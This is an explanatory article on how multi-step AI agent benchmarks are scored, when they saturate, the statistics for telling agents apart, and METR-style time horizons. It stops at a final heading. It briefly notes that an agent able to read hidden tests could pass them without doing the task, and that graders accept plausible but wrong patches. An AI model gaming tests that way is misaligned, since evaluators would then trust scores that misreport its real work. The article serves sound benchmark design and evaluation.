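# Benchmark saturation in multi-step AI tasks and the design of harder, checkable tests

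## What is a multi-step benchmark, and how is it scored?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of marking the results. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems and to follow progress from year to year, which only works while the systems get different scores. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score near the highest mark achievable in practice and chance alone could explain the gaps between them. Tests of language understanding have been saturating for years. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues noted in *GAIA* (2023) that models passed the human score on GLUE, a 2018 collection of such tests, within a year. Benchmarks made of longer practical tasks, such as repairing a bug in a large program or rebooking a customer's flight, are now becoming saturated too.

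Most of the older tests are lists of questions. MMLU, for example, has over 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and a program compares the model's answers with the key. A multi-step benchmark gives the model a computer in a known state (with a folder of code, say, or a working copy of a shopping website) and an instruction about what to do there. The model takes an action, such as running a command or clicking a button, receives the result, and chooses its next action. It continues until it stops or reaches a limit on steps, time or money. A model working in this way is called an agent. The score depends mostly on what the agent has produced by the end, such as changed files, new database entries, or a submitted answer.

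The budget varies widely between benchmarks. In *OSWorld*, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) stopped their agents after 15 actions. Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in 2026, allows eight hours per task.

The line between the two kinds of test isn't sharp. In *Work Agents*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) treat question answering as the minimal case of delegated work, in which the agent reads material but doesn't change it.

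### The parts of a task

One runnable problem in a benchmark is a task instance. Terminal-Bench, whose tasks involve typing commands into a text window, shows the parts clearly because each task is a folder. Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, list four components:

- a written instruction
- an environment, meaning an isolated software container with the files and programs the task needs
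- a set of tests
- a reference solution

The agent works from the instruction and the environment. The tests are the grader, the procedure for deciding whether the agent did the task. The ground truth is whatever the grader compares the result with. In Terminal-Bench, it is the behaviour the tests require; in other benchmarks, it is a known answer, an expected end state or a reference file. The benchmark's builders can run the reference solution to confirm that the task is possible and that a correct result passes.

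The ground truth has to stay hidden, since an agent that can read the tests can write something that passes them without doing the task. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has run the grader in a separate container and copied the agent's finished files into it, which prevents many kinds of cheating.

### The model and its scaffold

A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs other software to pass its commands to the computer and return the results. This software is called a scaffold, or sometimes a harness, and it gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Terminus 2, which the Terminal-Bench team released alongside its benchmark, is about as simple as a scaffold can be. At each step, it sends the model the current contents of the terminal. The model replies with an analysis, a plan and some commands, and Terminus 2 types the commands into the terminal. The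 model can also mark the task complete in its reply.

A score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together, and changing the scaffold can change the score greatly. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software repair problems, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

Pi and colleagues expect elaborate scaffolds to matter less as models improve. Some recent figures fit that. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in OpenAI's comparison and 82.7% in the scaffold Anthropic used. But scaffolds can still change scores a lot. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, one OpenAI model scored 62.7% in a neutral scaffold and 99.9% in OpenAI's own, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

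Organizations that publish scores choose scaffolds differently. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety runs every model in the same scaffold, Terminus 2, so that no developer benefits from its own software. Epoch AI, a research group, lists each model on Terminal-Bench with the best-performing scaffold anyone has submitted for it. The Center's method is better for comparing models on equal terms, though a common scaffold may still suit some models more than others. Epoch's method comes closer to estimating what a model can do once somebody has tuned the software around it.

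### A SWE-bench problem from start to finish

SWE-bench is the best-known benchmark of this kind for programming. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from the history of GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss changes. A user who finds a bug opens an "issue" describing it. A programmer with a fix submits a "pull request", and the project's maintainers merge the change if they accept it. Good projects also keep automated tests, which check whether the code behaves as it should, and a careful programmer adds a test along with the fix.

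Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and discarded every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 task instances. The method is attractive because the ground truth already existed. A human had fixed each problem and had usually written a test that could distinguish a fixed program from a broken one.

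One of the problems comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user gave the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" to a function called kernS, which should turn it into a formula. The function crashed because it used a variable, kern, before giving it a value. The agent receives the text of this issue and a copy of the whole codebase from before the fix. Codebases in SWE-bench average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, not counting tests, while the average human fix touches 33 lines.

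A sensible agent would run the user's example to reproduce the crash, search for kernS, read the function, edit it and run the example again. The grader gives no credit for these individual steps. When the agent stops, the grader takes its edit as a patch (a file listing the changed lines), applies it to the codebase, and runs two groups of tests that the agent has not seen.

The FAIL_TO_PASS tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. Here, the relevant test checks that kernS returns the formula 2*x/(x-1) when given "(2*x)/(x-1)". If an agent silenced the crash by having the function return nothing, this test would still fail. The PASS_TO_PASS tests passed both before and after the human fix, and are used to catch damage to the rest of the program. The typical SWE-bench problem has about 51 of these regression tests.

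The agent resolves the issue only if every test in both groups passes. A patch that fixes the crash but breaks one regression test scores zero. The grader never compares the agent's patch with the human one, so the agent can use a different fix.

Most scores that developers now quote come from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem subset of SWE-bench. OpenAI produced it in 2024 with the benchmark's creators and 93 professional programmers, after finding that many of the original problems had vague descriptions or unfair tests. The programmers also estimated how long each fix would take a person who knew what to do. They estimated under 15 minutes for 196 of the problems and more than an hour for only 45.

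### The other main benchmarks

Five more names come up constantly, and they differ mainly in where the agent works and what the grader inspects.

- GAIA has 466 questions that take some combination of web browsing, file reading and calculation to answer, such as how many patients enrolled in a particular acne trial, and its grader compares the agent's short final answer with the single known one.
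- For WebArena, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, and wrote 812 tasks whose graders check either the agent's answer or the state of the site.
- OSWorld has 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software, which the agent operates by mouse and keyboard, and a script written for each task inspects the resulting files or settings (whether Amazon's cookies are gone from the browser, for instance).
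- In τ-bench, or tau-bench, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), the agent is a customer service representative, a second language model plays the customer, and the grader compares the final database with the only outcome that the company's policy and the customer's wishes allow.
- Terminal-Bench covers command-line work from building software to fitting scientific data, and its grader is a set of tests run on what the agent produced.

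### From verdicts to a pass rate

A run on SWE-bench Verified gives each of the 500 problems a score of 1 if the agent resolves it and 0 if it doesn't. The pass rate is the average of these scores, so an agent that resolves 400 problems has a pass rate of 80%.

Another 500 problems of the same kind would have given a slightly different number. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests treating a benchmark's problems as a random draw from an imaginary, much larger pool, and asking how far the score would wander from draw to draw. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the standard error of a pass rate $p$ on $n$ problems is

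$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018$$

or about 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, so a score of 80% is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from 76.5% to 83.5%.

Comparing two agents is harder because both scores contain random error. If both agents score around 80% and the analyst has only the two totals, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so a gap smaller than roughly 5 points could easily be due to chance. Miller recommends comparing the agents problem by problem. Agents tend to find the same problems hard, and this comparison cancels out the variation they share. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, a gap of 3.5 points would be enough.

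Many agent benchmarks have far fewer than 500 problems. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, so a single run scoring 80% would have a standard error of about 5 points. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini scored 58.2% on 165 GAIA questions with one scaffold at low reasoning effort, and 55.8% with another at high effort. Each score has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so the 2.4-point gap is little evidence of a difference between the scaffolds or the effort settings.

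Running every task several times averages out the luck of each attempt, but not the luck of which tasks are in the benchmark. In an example of Miller's where task difficulty is spread evenly, four attempts per task halve the score's variance, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

The formula also assumes that the problems are independent, which is doubtful here. SWE-bench draws on only 12 projects, and WebArena's 812 tasks are variations on 241 templates. An agent that does well on one problem will probably do well on others from the same project or template. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that correcting for this kind of dependence tripled the standard error. The estimate of 1.8 points is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

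A pass rate also doesn't show how dependable an agent is. For customer service, Yao and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. (The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds.) GPT-4o passed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. Its pass^8 would have been about 2% if every attempt at every task had the same independent 61% chance of success, and 61% if it had always passed the same tasks and always failed the rest. The actual figure was in between because GPT-4o handled some tasks reliably and got a good many others right only some of the time.

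### Where the scores stand

The table compares the outdated scores from these benchmarks' early papers with later results. R&D World (2026) took the OSWorld figure from the developers' own documents. The SWE-bench figure comes from the blog of CodingFleet, a software vendor, which credits it to Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model.

| Benchmark | Best agent in the first paper | People | Later result |
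| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench | 1.96% (2023) | no figure | 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified (2026) |
| GAIA | 15% (2023) | 92% | about 90% (early 2026) |
| WebArena | 14.41% (2023) | 78.24% | above 70% (early 2026) |
| OSWorld | 12.24% (2024) | 72.36% | about 85% on the revised OSWorld-Verified (mid-2026) |
| τ-bench | about 61% retail, 35% airline (2024) | no figure | 96% in telecom, a domain added later (2025) |

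The scores within each row are only roughly comparable, because the scaffolds changed along with the models, and the tasks changed too in several cases. The 1.96% on SWE-bench came from Claude 2 writing its patch in one go, using files picked out by a search program, with no agent involved. τ-bench has also been revised, and *J-tau* (2026), which describes a Japanese version, reports that the English original still contains some tasks that no agent can solve.

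Two of these benchmarks, OSWorld and Terminal-Bench, have harder successors. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 72.6% for that model on OSWorld 2.0. Terminal-Bench has changed the most. The best result on version 2.1 in R&D World's chart is 91.9%, from a version of GPT-5.6 that runs several agents at once. Version 3.0 replaced the tasks with harder ones, and the best agent at its release scored 34.4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, running in the Claude Code scaffold both times, scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0.

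## When is a benchmark saturated, and how can that be shown?

People use "saturated" for at least three situations, and a benchmark can be in one without being in the others, so a high score doesn't settle whether a benchmark is saturated.

A benchmark can still distinguish between AI systems after they pass human level, so reaching that level isn't enough to show saturation, although some people use the word that way. By their definition OSWorld is saturated, since the best agents score about 85% on its revised version and people scored 72.36% on the original. Yet the benchmark can still separate an agent at 75% from one at 85%. Many benchmarks, including SWE-bench and τ-bench, also have no human score to compare with.

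Others call a benchmark saturated when scores have reached a ceiling. The ceiling can be well below 100%, because some tasks may have wrong answer keys or impossible requirements. Nobody knows exactly where it is, so people tend to infer it from slowing progress. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* uses the word this way. The best system on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, was 91% accurate in 2021, and the 2022 record was only 0.1 percentage points higher. Slow progress is weak evidence of a ceiling, though, because that year's systems may have stalled below it.

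A benchmark can also stop distinguishing between the top systems, which is what matters to anyone choosing between two agents or checking whether a new model is better than the last. This can happen at any score. If ten agents all score about 40%, the benchmark can't rank them, even though most of its tasks remain unsolved.

### Saturation and stagnation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated only when its top models are statistically tied and close to its practical ceiling. If the top models are tied but not near the ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated. Neither definition depends on human performance.

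MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, is a clear case of saturation, because the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. LiveBench, which its builders update regularly to keep its questions out of training data, looks like a case of stagnation, because the top five models were within 1.1 points of each other at only about 79%.

A better model has almost no room to show its advantage on a saturated benchmark, so anyone who wants to rank models needs a new one. On a stagnated benchmark, by contrast, the next generation of models may well score clearly higher than current ones. In their conference slides, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as a benchmark where models clustered below the ceiling until changes in model design separated their scores.

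Saturation can be a sign of success, because models that have mastered an ability should all score near the maximum on a good test of it.

### A saturation index, step by step

Akhtar and colleagues also propose measuring a benchmark's saturation on a scale from 0 to 1. The calculation uses only the number of tasks $n$ and the scores of the first- and fifth-ranked models, $s_1$ and $s_5$.

The calculation begins with the standard error of each score. The formula is the one from the previous section, except that an "effective" number of tasks, $n_{eff} = n^{0.5}$, replaces $n$. Combining the errors of the two scores gives the standard error of the difference between them:

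$$SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n_{eff}} + \frac{s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{eff}}}$$

Next, $R$ expresses the gap between the two models as a multiple of that error, and $S$ converts it into the index:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_\Delta}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

If the first and fifth models have the same score, $R$ is 0 and $S$ is 1. As the gap grows relative to the error, $S$ falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high when $S$ is at least 0.9, high from 0.7, moderate from 0.3, low from 0.01 and very low below that.

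Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, the best agent scores 80.0% and the fifth scores 76.4%. The effective number of tasks is $\sqrt{500}$, or about 22.4, so

$$SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.764 \times 0.236}{22.4}} \approx 0.123$$

$$R = \frac{0.036}{0.123} \approx 0.29, \qquad S = e^{-0.085} \approx 0.92$$

This is very high saturation. With the same scores but the full 500 tasks in place of 22.4, the standard error drops to 0.026, $R$ rises to 1.38 and $S$ falls to 0.15, which is low saturation.

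The study takes the square root of $n$ because its benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the full $n$ the largest ones would have tiny standard errors and almost no measured saturation. This reason is more practical than statistical. Similar tasks do carry less information than independent ones, which justifies some reduction in $n$. But cutting 500 tasks to 22 multiplies the standard error by 4.7, whereas the correction in Miller's reading-test example only tripled it.

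The full-$n$ figure of 0.15 is also easy to misread. It corresponds to an $R$ of 1.38, which is below 1.96, so the usual 95% test still can't separate the first agent from the fifth. A gap that only just passes that test gives an $S$ of about 0.02. The category labels were chosen to suit the square root and don't make sense without it.

The table gives the index for five of the benchmarks in the study. The last column shows the index recalculated with the full number of questions.

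| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | $S$ with $n^{0.5}$ | $S$ with full $n$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, counts as highly saturated in the study, yet an ordinary statistical test on all 1,000 problems would separate its first and fifth models. Both methods put the five benchmarks in the same order, as far as the rounded figures show. Across the whole study, Akhtar and colleagues found that rankings using $n^{0.5}$ and full $n$ correlated at 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. When they compared the first model with the third instead of the fifth,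 48.3% stayed in the same category. The index therefore seems reasonable for ordering benchmarks by how closely their top models are bunched, but much less reliable for counting how many are saturated.

$S$ also leaves out half of the definition, which is how close the top models are to the benchmark's ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues had no independent estimate of each ceiling, so they used the best observed score instead, which automatically places the best model at the ceiling. This is why LiveBench gets a higher $S$ than MATH-500 even though LiveBench's top models miss about a fifth of the questions. A high $S$ is evidence that the top models are tied, but finding out whether higher scores are possible takes a separate check.

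### Which benchmarks saturate?

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks. They looked for benchmarks in highly cited research papers and in 61 reports that large AI developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. A benchmark from the developers' reports generally had to appear in at least five of them. They added others to fill gaps, such as a shortage of multilingual benchmarks. A group of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, including its age, its size, who wrote the questions and whether the answers were public.

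Only four of the 60 benchmarks test agents on multi-step tasks: SWE-bench, τ-bench and two versions of Terminal-Bench. Most of the others are lists of questions, so the results may not fully apply to agents.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The count depends on the square root, as explained above.

Among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. This difference is smaller than one might expect, and the trend with age wasn't statistically significant on its own. The 42.9% figure is probably more notable, since it means a large share of benchmarks saturate while still new. In a regression that included many properties, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of the index.

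Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, but this is partly because the index falls as the number of questions rises, even if the scores stay the same. If the benchmark in the worked example had 5,000 tasks and the same two scores, $S$ would be 0.76 instead of 0.92. More tasks reduce chance error, so bigger benchmarks are better at ranking models, but the finding isn't independent evidence that they keep models' scores further apart.

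Having experts write the questions may help delay saturation. The 24 expert-written benchmarks showed less saturation than crowdsourced ones of comparable age, and a few, such as ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, were still unsaturated after long exposure. But there were only 18 crowdsourced benchmarks, and they were older on average. The paper's abstract presents the benefit of expert curation as a finding, while the body says only that expert-driven design may help, which fits the data better.

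Several other properties made little or no difference:

- Multiple-choice benchmarks were about as saturated as those with open-ended answers.
- Benchmarks that generate questions from templates did not differ significantly from the rest, though only 14 of the 60 used templates.
- Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.
- Heavily cited benchmarks were more saturated, and this association was no longer significant once the analysis took age into account.

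Akhtar and colleagues compared 52 public benchmarks with 8 private ones and found similar levels of saturation. The most emphasized conclusion has been that private test sets gave no protection, but eight is too few to rule out a large effect. For example, if 26 of the 52 public benchmarks had been saturated and only 1 of the 8 private ones, a standard exact test would still have given a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

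The study supports the claim that keeping a test private isn't enough to prevent saturation. This is to be expected, because even if secrecy stops a model from memorizing the answers, the model can still get better at the task. The study doesn't rule out that privacy affects how quickly a benchmark saturates.

### Sorting agents into tiers

An index based on two scores discards a lot of information. Some agent leaderboards publish whether each agent solved each task, which allows a much more sensitive comparison. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) used these records to test the SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and OSWorld-Verified leaderboards.

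They sorted the agents on each leaderboard into tiers. The top agent leads the first tier. Each agent down the ranking joins the current tier unless it is significantly worse than that tier's leader, in which case it starts and leads a new tier.

Comparing ten agents could produce false splits for two reasons. The leader is the best of many, so its score is probably partly luck. Ten agents also make 45 pairs, so a few would look different by chance if each pair got its own 5% test. Dong and colleagues dealt with both problems by shuffling the agents' names within each task many times, which simulates agents that are all equally good. A real gap counts as significant only if it is larger than the biggest gaps that shuffling produces across all pairs, with each gap scaled by how much it varies from task to task. This limits the chance of any false split to about 5%.

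In September 2024, 19.2 points separated first from tenth place on SWE-bench Verified, and the top ten agents formed three tiers. Since March 2025, the top ten have formed only one or two tiers. In September 2026, the spread was 3.6 points and the top ten formed a single tier, although two tiers appeared in 59% of the simulated benchmarks that Dong and colleagues created by resampling the tasks. The top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also formed one tier. OSWorld-Verified had two tiers, a leading pair and a tied group behind it, but only seven of its top ten agents had task-by-task data. On all three leaderboards, no agent differed significantly from the one ranked directly below it.

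A weak test could produce the same result. Dong and colleagues estimate that this one has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6.3 points. When they ran it on ten real leaderboard entries spaced about 5.7 points apart, it placed each in its own tier. The largest gap between neighbours in the SWE-bench top ten was 1.4 points.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, reached a similar conclusion with a simpler method. To compare two agents, they looked only at the tasks that exactly one of them solved. If $b$ is the number that only the first agent solved and $c$ the number that only the second solved, the difference is significant roughly when

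$$|b - c| \geq 1.96\sqrt{b + c}$$

Among the top thirty agents on SWE-bench Verified, agents adjacent in the ranking typically had different results on 61 of the 500 tasks. At that level of disagreement, one agent would need to solve about 15 more tasks than the other, or 3 percentage points, to be significantly better. The median gap was one task, and none of the 29 adjacent pairs differed significantly. The top two agents each solved 396 tasks.

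The same method works well when agents differ more in ability. On the full SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks and where agents scored from 0.2% to 52.6%, it separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. Leaderboards for question-and-answer tests can also have many ties, though fewer. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found that 4 of the 9 neighbouring pairs in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, were too close to separate. The number rose to 6 after allowing for similarities between questions on the same subject.

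The tie on SWE-bench Verified applies to the official leaderboard, whose entries date from 2023 to 2025 and don't include the 93.9% reported for Claude Mythos Preview. That score is nearly 15 points above the official best, a lead that would be easy to detect, so the tier analysis doesn't show that the strongest models of 2026 are tied with the listed agents.

Agents in the same tier aren't necessarily equally able, either. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) describes a programming benchmark with tasks written by experts in codebases that the agents haven't seen before. Four models that scored within 0.9 points of each other on DeepSWE v1.1, another programming benchmark, were 34.8 points apart on this one. The two benchmarks use different scaffolds and scoring methods, which may account for some of the spread, but a gap that large makes it hard to treat a tie on a single benchmark as evidence of equal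 ability.

### The grader's errors are larger than the gaps

The tests above allow for luck in which tasks a benchmark contains. They take the grader's verdicts as correct, and SWE-bench's verdicts often aren't. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used language models to write additional tests for SWE-bench Verified, including tests aimed at plausible but wrong fixes that the original tests accept. (A later section covers audits of this kind in detail.)

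Yu and colleagues ran the strengthened tests on the passing patches of the top thirty agents, and Dong and colleagues used the results to check the ranking. The tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches, with rates ranging from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents. At the median rate, an agent with 390 passes would have about 69 false passes, while neighboring agents on the leaderboard are typically one or two tasks apart.

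The share of false passes differs between agents by more than chance would explain, so the ranking is unreliable. If the share were the same for every agent, all the scores would be too high but the ranking would be unchanged. After the correction, 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been tied swapped places.

Dong and colleagues also deleted the same share of passes at random, and this reversed about 8 pairs, as the correction had. The order of neighbours in the ranking was already mostly noise, and any change of that size would reshuffle it, so the corrected order is not necessarily the true one.

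The strengthened tests did separate a leading group from the rest, shrinking the top tier of the top thirty agents from 23 to 5. The 18 agents that dropped out of that tier remained almost completely tied with one another. These results assume the strengthened tests are correct, but some of them may reject good patches.

### How a ranking can fail while tasks remain unsolved

The best agents on the official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard each fail at least a hundred tasks, a fifth of the total. The benchmark still can't rank them, because a task helps to rank two agents only if one solves it and the other doesn't.

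Liu and colleagues counted how many of the 500 tasks distinguish the top ten agents. All ten solved 285 tasks and none solved another 51, so those 336 tasks affect every agent's score equally. The other 164 distinguish some of the ten agents from others, but far fewer distinguish any given pair. The top two had different results on only 36 tasks, and each solved 18 of them.

Deleting the 336 shared tasks would make the leaderboard look more informative, but it would not help separate the agents, because a paired test already ignores tasks on which both agents get the same result. Liu and colleagues tried a version of this by rescoring the top thirty on only the 209 tasks that divided the top twenty. The spread from first to thirtieth grew from 8.8 points to 18.7, but they still could not separate any neighbouring pair.

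Adding more tasks of the same kind would work eventually, but Liu and colleagues estimate that the leading pairs that weren't exactly level would typically need about 26,000 tasks. New tasks help much more if one agent consistently wins more of the disagreements. In their example, a pair that disagreed as often as before, but with one agent winning 60% of the disagreements, would need only about 900 tasks. Dong and colleagues instead argue for recording how good each result is, not only whether it passed.

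Under Akhtar and colleagues' definition, the official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard looks more stagnated than saturated. Its top agents are tied at 76% to 80%, but Dong and colleagues found that the top ten together had solved 91% of the tasks, so each agent must be failing some tasks that can be solved. The 91% probably overestimates the ceiling, because a false pass by any of the ten agents counts a task as solved. Claude Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% also suggests that there was room for higher scores, although it may include false passes too.

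## Why do improving agents exhaust a multi-step benchmark so quickly?

Scores on multi-step benchmarks can rise quickly because errors compound over a long task. Suppose an agent must get all 20 steps of a task right, and it gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It then finishes the task with probability $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. At 99% reliability per step, it finishes 82% of the time.

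| Steps in the task | 95% per step | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | about 0% | 0.7% | 61% |

Raising an agent's per-step success rate from 95% to 99% cuts its error rate by a factor of five. The length of task that the agent finishes half the time grows by about the same factor, from 13.5 steps to 69. (For a small error rate $\varepsilon$, this length is roughly $0.69/\varepsilon$ steps.) Every task between those two lengths goes from mostly failed to mostly passed. If most of a benchmark's tasks are in that range, a gain of four percentage points per step takes the benchmark from hard to nearly solved.

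### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Under the formula, any mistake fails the task, but an agent that sees its program crash can fix the mistake and carry on. An agent that gets 95% of steps right and repairs four in five of its mistakes does as well as one that gets 99% right and repairs nothing. Agents can therefore improve as much by checking their work as by making fewer mistakes.

The steps also aren't independent. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran GPT-5 repeatedly on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If every attempt had been an independent coin flip, six attempts would have all succeeded or all failed on only about 3% of tasks.

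Many failures probably occur because the model lacks a specific ability, so running it again doesn't help. When a new model has that ability, the task may go straight from always failed to always passed.

### The half-life model

Steps are also awkward to count, since one agent may do in a single command what another does in ten. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed measuring a task by the time a human needs for it, and assuming that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of that human time. Success then decays with task length $t$ the way a radioactive substance does:

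$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Here $h$ is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it completes half of the tasks. It completes a quarter of tasks twice that long and an eighth of tasks three times that long. Halving the failure rate doubles the half-life, much as in the step arithmetic.

The model also predicts that an agent will succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% of the time on tasks about one seventieth as long. An agent with a half-life of 12 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about ten minutes.

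### How METR measures a time horizon

Ord used METR's data. METR expresses an agent's ability as a time horizon, the length of task the agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. Agents then attempt each task several times, typically six to eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each agent's results:

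$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

In this formula, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve depends on the logarithm of the task's length, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from eight to sixteen.

The time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, though people often take it to be how long an agent can work on its own. Agents are usually several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. METR warns that its human testers come to each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Somebody who already knew the project would probably be quicker.

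Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, shows how this curve differs from the half-life model. In a March 2026 note on its modelling choices, METR put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 12 hours, and METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Under the half-life model, an agent with a 12-hour half-life would have an 80% horizon of nearly four hours. Opus 4.6 therefore fails more short tasks and passes more long ones than the half-life model predicts.

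Agents that get through the early part of a task may be more likely to get through the rest. Or tasks of the same length may vary a lot in difficulty, in which case the long tasks an agent passes are the easy ones. GPT-5's all-or-nothing results fit the second explanation better.

METR also tried a Weibull curve, which generalizes the half-life model by letting the failure rate rise or fall during a task. It predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting about as well as the logistic curve did, so the choice between them is largely one of convenience. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems, also treats the logistic curve as a convenient summary of the data, not as an account of how reasoning fails on harder problems.

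### How long should a benchmark last?

The logistic curve gives a rough estimate of how much an agent's horizon must grow for its score to rise from 20% to 80%. If all the benchmark's tasks are the same length, the factor is $16^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the curve's steepness. In METR's comparison, using one steepness for all agents gave the best predictions, and METR's figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.84. At that value, the horizon must grow about 27-fold, or 4.8 doublings.

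For models released since 2023, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimates that the horizon doubled every 131 days. At that pace, 4.8 doublings take about 21 months. A benchmark with a wider range of task lengths would last longer. METR's figures come from software work, so they may not apply to other kinds of task. Still, the estimate looks about right for OSWorld, whose best score rose from 12% in 2024 to about 85% in mid-2026. The same calculation gives 28 months for that rise, which actually took a little over two years.

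Agents probably master some tasks faster than this. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They analyzed the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks using item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together from who answered which questions correctly. They then examined how the estimated difficulties varied with human time.

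Difficulty for the models rose fairly steadily with task length over most of the range, but it was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

This may partly explain why SWE-bench Verified became saturated so quickly, since about two fifths of its problems are fixes estimated to take under 15 minutes. If difficulty is as flat there as in METR's suite, a model that could solve the easiest of those problems would have been close to solving many of the others. This is only a guess, because SWE-bench's tasks differ from METR's and its time estimates assume an engineer already familiar with the code.

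The flat stretch mainly changes the estimates for six models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. It matters much less for current models, and for the strongest ones Nguyen and Fithian's curves nearly coincide with the standard one. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they rescaled their own estimates of each model's ability, the results were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's numbers seem to work well as a general scale of ability, even in the range where reading them as minutes is misleading.

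METR had already conceded part of this in its March note. It called human time "a very imperfect proxy" for difficulty, and said that modelling a task's difficulty for AI separately from its human time would be a reasonable change but too large for that piece of work.

### Running out of long tasks

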